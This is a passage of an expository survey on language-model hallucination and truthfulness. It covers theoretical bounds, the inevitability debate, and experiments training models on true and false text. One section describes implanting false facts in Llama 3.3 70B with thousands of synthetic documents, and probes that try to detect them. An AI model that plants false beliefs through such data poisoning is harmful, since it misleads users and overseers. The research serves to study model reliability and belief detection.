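The main step in the proof shows why a better training method would not help. The training data does not depend on the birthdays of people who are not in it, so one can imagine choosing those birthdays at random after training. By then the classifier has labelled each of the 365 dates valid or invalid for each missing person. If it accepts a quarter of the dates, it has a 75% chance of rejecting the right one and, on average, a 25% chance of accepting a random wrong one. These error rates average to 50% whatever share of the dates it accepts, so the classifier does no better than chance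 on missing facts, and doubling its misclassification rate gives the whole missing mass.

The model that memorises and guesses sometimes says "I don't know", but only as often as its training documents do. People write that a date is unknown when they don't know it themselves, which is little indication of whether the model does. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would prevent most hallucinations.

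The theory predicts few errors about facts that appear often. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. However, Kalai and Vempala note that the theory does not explain why models invent academic references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear in several places, such as bibliographies, indexes and authors' web pages, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's weights have to store a great deal besides titles.

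### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true records, for example because it gave the wrong director for *Dune: Part Two*.

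As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That final 50% is well below the singleton rate, but miscalibration had also risen, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide to what should affect hallucination and did not strictly test the inequality.

The researchers then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by giving some training examples extra weight. In some bigram models, giving extra weight to only about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. They also fine-tuned two T5 models and two versions of GPT-2 on invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for particular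 facts stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have continued to improve slowly.

The results for GPT-2 complicate this. Repeating examples early in training reduced its hallucinations by 8–10%, but repeating examples late increased hallucinations. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to have a lower error rate but does not guarantee it, so it does not predict which kind of miscalibration will help. These models are also tiny by current standards, and the facts were presented in a fixed format.

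The method probably works, where it does, by making the model produce statements it has learned well more often. It gives the model no new information about the rest. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts in everything it writes. Other theoretical work, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, concerns the same trade-off. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

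### Causes other than missing facts

The validity bound covers errors from any cause that makes valid and invalid statements hard to tell apart, since any such cause can raise the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues discuss several causes besides missing facts.

A model may be too weak for the task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings and both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1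 spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one.

Some questions have a definite answer that takes too much computation to find. If a cipher is secure, no efficient program can recover a message without the key. So even if every request for a decryption in a body of text is followed by the correct message, a model calibrated to that text would give wrong decryptions almost every time.

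Prompts may also differ from anything common in the training text. For example, some models may give the wrong answer when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the usual question compares the materials without fixing the weight.

Finally, a model can copy errors from its training data, as in the Sydney example. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, tests for such errors. Kalai and colleagues give no theorem for them because a model fitted to false text will obviously reproduce some of it. This cause is also the one most directly related to the fact that the loss does not distinguish true sentences from false ones.

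### The dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a stronger conclusion with a different argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They let a function f give the correct output for every possible prompt, and define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and f's. They then ask whether some training procedure could produce a model that matches f on every prompt, no matter which computable function f is.

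Their proof that no model can do this uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. They number the models, including every stage of each one's training, and all possible prompts. They then choose f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that its answer to prompt 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to prompt 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one prompt. To make each model wrong about infinitely many prompts, they choose the correct answer to prompt n so that it differs from the answers of models 1 to n. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about prompt 5 and every prompt after it.

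The argument works for any design and any amount of training data, but f is chosen after the models, specifically to contradict them, so it need not resemble any question that people want answered. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the argument and add one that avoids this weakness, based on the halting problem. This is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many mistakes about halting, someone could list the corrections in a table, and the model and table together would solve the problem. So any model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes.

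Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument that a model must make infinitely many mistakes, but prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. There are only finitely many prompts below any given length, so a model could be wrong about every longer prompt and still rarely make a mistake if people seldom wrote such prompts. The theorem requires enough good training data and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. But the amount of data required could be impossible to obtain. They assume nothing about how the answers to different prompts are related, so a learner might have to see nearly every likely prompt.

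OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable on the more direct ground that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to anything it cannot handle. If its database is correct, it never states a falsehood.

Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although under their formal definition "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong for some choice of f. Even the calculator would be wrong if f assigned a different answer to 3 + 8. But someone who asks for a sum only needs the system to be right in ordinary arithmetic,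 not under every possible f. Mohsin and colleagues' halting theorem also leaves out abstention, because its models can only answer yes or no.

The computability results therefore show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must make false statements when it could decline to answer. However, the system with a database and a calculator would be much less useful than a chatbot, and the reply does not show that a model with broad knowledge can recognise all the questions it should decline.

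### Missing information and indifference to truth

The errors in the birthday theorem result from missing information. They cannot result from the loss rewarding false sentences as much as true ones, because no training document contains a false date. After reading the same documents, even a learner that cared only about truth would have to give each date a probability of 1/365 when predicting the birthday of someone it had never read about.

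Such a learner could decline to name a date, but a base model usually names one because it generates text by choosing tokens according to their probabilities. Assigning each date a probability of 1/365 accurately expresses ignorance. But if the model picks one of those dates and states it as a fact, the statement is false 364 times out of 365. Cross-entropy scores the prediction and does not penalize stating a guess, so the pretraining objective is indifferent to truth in this respect even when all the training text is true.

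The theorems do not support the claim that a model is internally indifferent to truth. The calibrated model in the first example gives each birthday it has learned 365 times the probability of any one of its guesses, so its probabilities distinguish learned birthdays from guesses. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with experiments that detect hallucinations using only the model itself, for example from its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. They would expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were accurate prediction.

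A signal of this kind indicates whether the model has information, not whether a statement is true. A model trained mostly on sentences that name Sydney as Australia's capital has plenty of information about the capital, but most of it is false. To identify Sydney as wrong, the model would need other training text that fits Canberra better. The birthday theorem rules out such help because it assumes that every fact is independent of the others, but real facts are often connected.

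## Experiments that train models on true and false text

Connections between facts might make a false claim harder to learn than a true one. For example, a document that names Sydney as Australia's capital conflicts with documents that place the parliament in Canberra. Researchers can test this by writing the training text themselves, so that they know which statements are false, how often each one appears and whether the errors follow a pattern.

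Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The main collection contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Because the two kinds of solution were equally common and had the same format, neither frequency nor style could explain a model's preference for the correct ones.

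In some versions of the collection, the errors were random. For example, a wrong solution might simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In other versions, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in the brackets, so that 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. A model can learn this rule and predict the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen, which it cannot do when the errors are random.

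### Counting every possible wrong answer

Researchers usually test which answer a model favours by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This is misleading when many wrong answers are possible. Suppose a problem has 12 wrong answers, the average in Krestnikov's main collection with random errors, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer and about 4% to each wrong one. The right answer is then more probable in every comparison, although the wrong answers together have a probability of 50%.

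Krestnikov's alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + total P(all possible wrong answers)).

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure, whether it has memorised the particular error that appeared with each problem or spreads its probability over all 12.

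The table gives averages over four training runs for each model size. A pairwise win means the model assigned a higher probability per token to the right solution than to the wrong solution in the training text.

| Parameters | Pairwise wins, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
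| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

For the 86-million-parameter model, the right answer's summed share against random errors was 59.0%, 9 percentage points above chance. The pairwise figure was 37.4 points above chance, so it overstates the advantage about fourfold.

The smaller models scored below 50%, but they may not have favoured errors, because they also gave probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related collection with no errors, the right answers had a share of only 64.1% at 3.5 million parameters, compared with 99.7% at 86 million. The summed share is therefore too low for small models and could hide a slight preference for right answers. On another collection, made with a different program, models favoured the right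 answers from 12 million parameters upwards, with a share of 59.4% at 86 million.

This preference does not lower the loss. As in the Canberra example, if two kinds of answer are equally common, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of them 50%. A model that always gave 59% to the right answer would have an average loss of 0.71 nats on this choice instead of 0.69. If the preference is real, it therefore comes from how these models learn. A plausible reason is that right answers follow rules that help with thousands of problems, while a model has to memorise each random error separately. However, Krestnikov's attempts to establish a mechanism of this kind failed.

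Scattered errors also do less harm than their number suggests when a model writes out an answer. A model that always chooses the most probable next token can reach the right answer because no single wrong answer is as probable. In tests with this method, 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%.

### Errors that follow a pattern

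When the errors were coherent, right answers had no advantage at any size. A single false rule gives each problem only one possible wrong answer, so the summed share is the same as a comparison with one wrong answer. The shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. They were below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were closer to 50%.

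Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs altered by consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

Errors can also follow a pattern that is more complicated than one rule but still partly learnable. In another experiment, each wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. Krestnikov tested models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems and compared the right answer's share with the combined share of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, the same set used for random errors. The right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% across the models with random errors, and 43.1% to 44.7% with the pattern based on one number's last digit. When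 the pattern depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the share was just under 50%. A pattern too complicated for the models to learn had about the same effect as random errors.

A share below 50% does not show that the models preferred the false pattern. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly and copied the frequencies would score 50%. At 474 million parameters, the right answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern selected, by about 65% to 35%. Its share fell below half only when the other possible wrong answers were included. The models may have shifted towards false answers, or they may have become less sure of the multiplication. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities, which are not enough to tell which happened.

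The finding that coherent errors go unfiltered had one exception, a false rule that added a constant to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the right answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and differences in length cannot explain this result. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but the rule may have been at a disadvantage because it conflicted with the correct arithmetic in the rest of the same solution. Errors that follow a single rule are therefore not always as easy to learn as the truth.

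### Withdrawn claims and limits

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, and that this preference is stronger when the competing false system is more complicated. A collection of random errors, for example, takes more information to describe than one rule does. The paper's title refers to this idea, which Krestnikov no longer regards as established.

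The evidence for the claim about complexity came from misleading comparisons. When the number of false rules in a collection rose from one to two, pairwise wins for the right answer rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but its summed share hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). In another experiment, Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64. The right answer's share against the one error in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its summed share fell to 51.3%. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim. The current version of the paper also drops the claims that models favour coherent errors over the truth and that the preference for right answers exists at every size.

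Krestnikov worked alone and mostly used synthetic mathematics, where a program can list every possible wrong answer, which is impossible for most ordinary text. The network's design may also matter. On new problems with random errors, a model with a design like GPT-2's and 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%, while one of nearly the same size based on the newer Qwen3 design scored 56.8%. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models, which are trained on many other documents relevant to a typical false claim, whereas his models were trained on little besides the two competing sets of solutions.

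### Implanting false facts in a trained model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model that already had extensive knowledge, to accept false facts. For each of 24 facts, they prepared a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages, with a loss like the one used in pretraining. The false documents for one fact totaled about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate.

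They sorted the facts into four categories, according to how hard they expected them to be to implant.

| Category | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
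| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. Some of their tests check whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. For example, one set of training documents gave the standard temperature for baking cakes as 450°F, although cakes usually bake at about 350°F. The researchers then asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the false temperature or the true one. Trained models generally applied the false facts in tasks like these,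 but did so less successfully when the facts were egregious.

Other tests pressured the model to give up the false fact. The researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Models that had only received the false fact in a persuasive prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on the documents usually kept to it and sometimes argued back. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained in the same way, rarely changed its position even with 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the false figure, 450°F.

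The researchers also trained a probe on the models' activations for true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. Outside the egregious category, it mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after training on 20 false and 20 true facts. This time the researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each probe on a fact it had not seen. The probes detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods and two of the five about events before the cutoff, but missed the other three and all those about events after the cutoff. The model may not disbelieve even the falsehoods that the probes detected. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked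 up traces of this wording instead.

The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Models usually adopted plausible falsehoods after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while training on more documents continued to improve results for egregious ones. More varied text also helped. For one egregious falsehood, the model's answers to open-ended questions agreed with it 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times. The probability that the original model gave to false answers in a multiple-choice test predicted success well, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures.

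Training on next-token prediction therefore did little to prevent the model from learning false claims about golf or Roman concrete. An inverse cube law was harder to implant because of what the model had already learned, but earlier training could in principle protect a falsehood just as well. If Llama had first been trained on millions of documents describing an inverse cube law, the correct law would presumably have been harder to implant than the false one.

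It is debatable whether these models believe the implanted facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may treat a claim as true only in some contexts. Conversely, a model can answer a direct question correctly and still be affected by false training text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and tested them in a game about capital cities. Even when a model stated a fact correctly, its choices in the game leaned towards the false answer. They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. These models still wrote that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests.

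Training a model on one false fact can also affect how it handles other claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each. They measured how strongly the models' activations pointed to words such as "false" and "wrong" while processing various claims. This signal was much weaker for the false fact a model had been trained on but remained for other false facts. However, the training also made the models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River.

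### Learning which sources are reliable

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to be making a false claim. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions mentioned were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. The model adopted the false facts about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but also made the documents more generic. Stating the false fact clearly and staying consistent with the description of the false world mattered much more.

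By contrast, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can learn to absorb more from a source that has proved reliable. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on text about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Short definitions linked the aliases to the people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, each representing a different source. The tags were random strings, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them.

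In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions and, as separate examples, questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always matched the definitions tagged as reliable and never matched those tagged as unreliable. For example, a reliable definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the answer to a question about what xyz did would be "Queen". An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The model could therefore use the reliable definitions to predict answers, but not the unreliable ones.

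In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. All the definitions were correct, but there were no questions or answers to show this. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict them about equally well, but it made more use of those tagged reliable when it answered questions.

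The tag could outweigh the evidence about a particular person. In one version, each tag correctly indicated whether the definition was right for only 95% of the people in the first stage. The model then absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable tag.

These differences were statistically clear but small on questions like those in training, and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. On the direct questions, the models absorbed definitions with a third tag, which had not appeared in the first stage, even better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this result, which makes it harder to describe the effect simply as trust in a good source. Among Pythia models, the effect was noticeable only in those with at least a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.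 It also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles.

One possible explanation is that learning a reliable definition also moves the model towards the correct answers. After the first stage, the weight changes from reliable definitions were more similar to those from the matching questions and answers than the changes from unreliable definitions were. The researchers measured this similarity but do not know what causes it. Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable kind. It probably does not look up the tag while answering, because a probe could not identify the tag from the model's activations then.

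*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as inference to an explanation. The first-stage answers confirm one source and contradict the other, which would make sense if only the source they confirm were reliable. In a similarly structured experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two sources make conflicting claims about what various chatbots do, and demonstrations of some of the chatbots confirm one source. The researchers then test whether the model follows that source for chatbots without demonstrations.

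Models can also learn to treat marked text in a prompt as true, even when that text is mostly false. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents that each came after a tagged false fact and were consistent with it. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

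### Frequency and style

Ordinary training text has no labels for reliable sources, but a model could respond to how often a claim appears and how its authors write. Frequency has a strong effect. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the more often a fact appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to recall it correctly. This relationship appears early in pretraining and strengthens later.

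In Krestnikov's experiments with coherent errors, models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors misled models less, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's summed share of probability at 86 million parameters was 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. The correct answer also won 76.3% of pairwise comparisons, because several wrong answers divided the remaining probability. A widely repeated myth in training data is therefore more likely to mislead a model than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

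Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, varied the style of writing and kept frequency equal. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of biographical details, such as different birth dates and universities. For example, five texts presented one set in the style of a newspaper, and five presented the other in the style of a novel. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the texts and tested which details the model assigned a higher probability.

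| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the details in the first style |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The preference for formal text was modest and uneven. When newspapers and novels conflicted, the model favored the newspaper version in 80.1% of cases about birth dates but only 55.0% of those about employers. Other models showed the same tendency, and in the Pythia family it grew with model size. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so a match in style between training and test sentences does not explain the results.

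Li and colleagues suggest that models favour the styles that agreed most often with other text during pretraining. They tested this with two groups of invented newspapers that gave conflicting biographies of the same people. For some people, they added more biographies that mostly agreed with the first group. For others, the model had only one version from each group. The model favoured the first group's version of these people too, and more strongly when the added biographies had agreed with that group more often. When the added biographies had supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

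The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the additional biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels by nine to one. This suggests that the original preference reflects agreement with other text and not anything special about formal writing. However, the experiments used fine-tuning on synthetic biographies, so they do not establish how the preference first arose in pretraining.

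A similar effect occurs when conflicting documents appear in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

### Why credibility matters in some experiments

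The findings of Slocum and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues may be compatible, because only Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model a reason to distinguish between sources. The first stage of their training repeatedly showed that one tag helped to predict answers and the other did not. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the new documents about a fact supported the same false claim, and each rewrite changed the credibility of the whole collection, so the model never saw a respected institution and an anonymous author disagree. Forty thousand consistent documents may also have been enough to implant a plausible claim regardless of its apparent source.

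The names of people and institutions may also be a weaker guide to a text's accuracy than its writing style. Many names appear in both accurate and inaccurate documents, whereas text in a style such as newspaper prose may have agreed with other text more consistently. This would fit Li and colleagues' results and the small effect that Slocum and colleagues found when they removed technical language. A more direct test would be to train a model on two equally large sets of realistic documents that contradict each other, one attributed to well-known institutions and the other to anonymous authors.

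Even a model that passed this test might not be responding to truth. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, text with the reliable tag was reliable because it agreed with the questions and answers in the training text. If those answers had been false, the model would have had the same reason to learn more from a false source that agreed with them. The researchers warn that an unreliable source could seem reliable in this way if enough other documents repeat the same conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings.

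## Whether models distinguish true from false internally

Distinguishing true statements from false ones can help a language model predict text, even though its loss contains no term for truth, because different sentences tend to follow each. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth. The next sentence may well say that this is an old misconception. After a statement that the Earth orbits the sun, the text is more likely to move on to other planets.

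Writers rarely correct a mistake right after making it, so this benefit would be small if it came only from corrections. But a model could also use the fact that some sources are usually right and others are often wrong.

### The persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) contrast two sources on COVID vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while the website InfoWars writes that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. To predict either text, a model has to infer what kind of source wrote it. No source is right about everything, but sources that are right about medicine may share features with sources that are right about economics, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call a group of sources that share such features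 a persona, and propose that a model infers from the context whether the persona is truthful, represents this in its activations, and continues the text accordingly.

Joshi and colleagues looked for an internal representation of truthfulness in Alpaca, an early assistant model, using questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. A probe given only the model's activations on the question predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines a classifier's misses and false alarms, peaked at about 65%. Since the model had not yet written an answer, the probe must have used something about the question. Joshi and colleagues think it used the question's style or a false assumption in it.

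Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA. On the other 164 questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. This suggests that the model adopted a general manner of answering, since it could not have learned the facts it needed from the training questions. However, they point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

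Joshi and colleagues tested whether such a representation depends on the training data by training small models from scratch on arithmetic equations. Each equation began with a token for the agent who supposedly wrote it. The equations used invented operators, each with two interpretations. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. The researchers randomly chose one interpretation of each operator as the true one.

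In one version of the data, two agents used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was generally truthful. The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the data contained generally truthful agents.

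The models could also extend an agent's behaviour to a new operator. When the data contained generally truthful agents, a model that had seen another agent be truthful about three operators predicted that it would be truthful about a fourth. Without generally truthful agents in the data, the model predicted that this agent would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the most similar agent was wrong about that operator.

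Probes recovered the true answer from the activations at the equals sign in 92–100% of cases and the false answer in 79–96%, whichever agent the equation named. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored less than 50%. The model therefore seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the agent. If large models work the same way, a false answer does not show that the model had not computed the true one.

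In the arithmetic experiment, the model learned which agents agreed with one another and predicted that they would keep agreeing. The experiment cannot show that the model learned which agents were right, because the researchers chose the true interpretations at random, and swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave every equation unchanged. As with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tagged sources, agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

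### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate how much a model could gain by distinguishing true statements from false ones. They assume that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than others to add that the Earth is flat.

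In a simplified world, every text contains two statements, each of which links a subject to an attribute, such as France to Paris. In a true text both attributes are correct, and in a false text both are random. Suppose that 90% of texts are true and that a model has memorised all the correct attributes. If it doesn't use the first statement, its best prediction for the second gives the correct attribute a probability of about 90%.

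This adds 0.15 bits to the model's loss when the text is true. When the text is false, the model has only 10% of its probability left to spread over all the attributes, which adds 3.32 bits compared with a model that has classified the text as false. The average increase is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A model can avoid nearly all of this increase by checking the first statement against what it has memorised.

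If ρ is the share of true texts and there are very many possible attributes, the saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, 0.47 bits when 90% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. A model trained on mostly accurate text therefore has less to gain from the distinction than one trained on an even mixture. The saving applies only to the second attribute, so it would be much smaller when averaged over all the tokens in a document.

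### Memorisation followed by separation

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer model on texts of this kind, which was simple enough for them to inspect its weights. When the model processes "France", it adds a component for Paris to its activations and subtracts one for France; when it processes "Paris", it does the reverse. These components largely cancel after a true statement, but not after "France" and "Rome", because the model has added Paris and Italy and subtracted France and Rome.

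The activations therefore form a longer vector after a false statement. The model then normalises the vector, rescaling it to a fixed length. This shrinks the model's prediction for the next attribute more after a false statement, so the model spreads its probability more evenly. Normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. The researchers proved that no linear probe could do this in their simplified model without normalisation.

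They next trained a less restricted one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even after a false statement. The separation between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. The separation took longer to appear when 99.9% of the texts were true, and it never appeared when all of them were true.

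Small models trained on ordinary English sentences, such as statements about where people work, went through the same two stages. But each model saw only one kind of fact, so the experiments do not show how a model could come to use the same distinction for workplaces, capitals and chemistry.

### Evidence from larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, using versions saved at different points in its pretraining. They gave each version a fact to complete after several statements that were either all true or all false, and trained a probe to tell the two contexts apart. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

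| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

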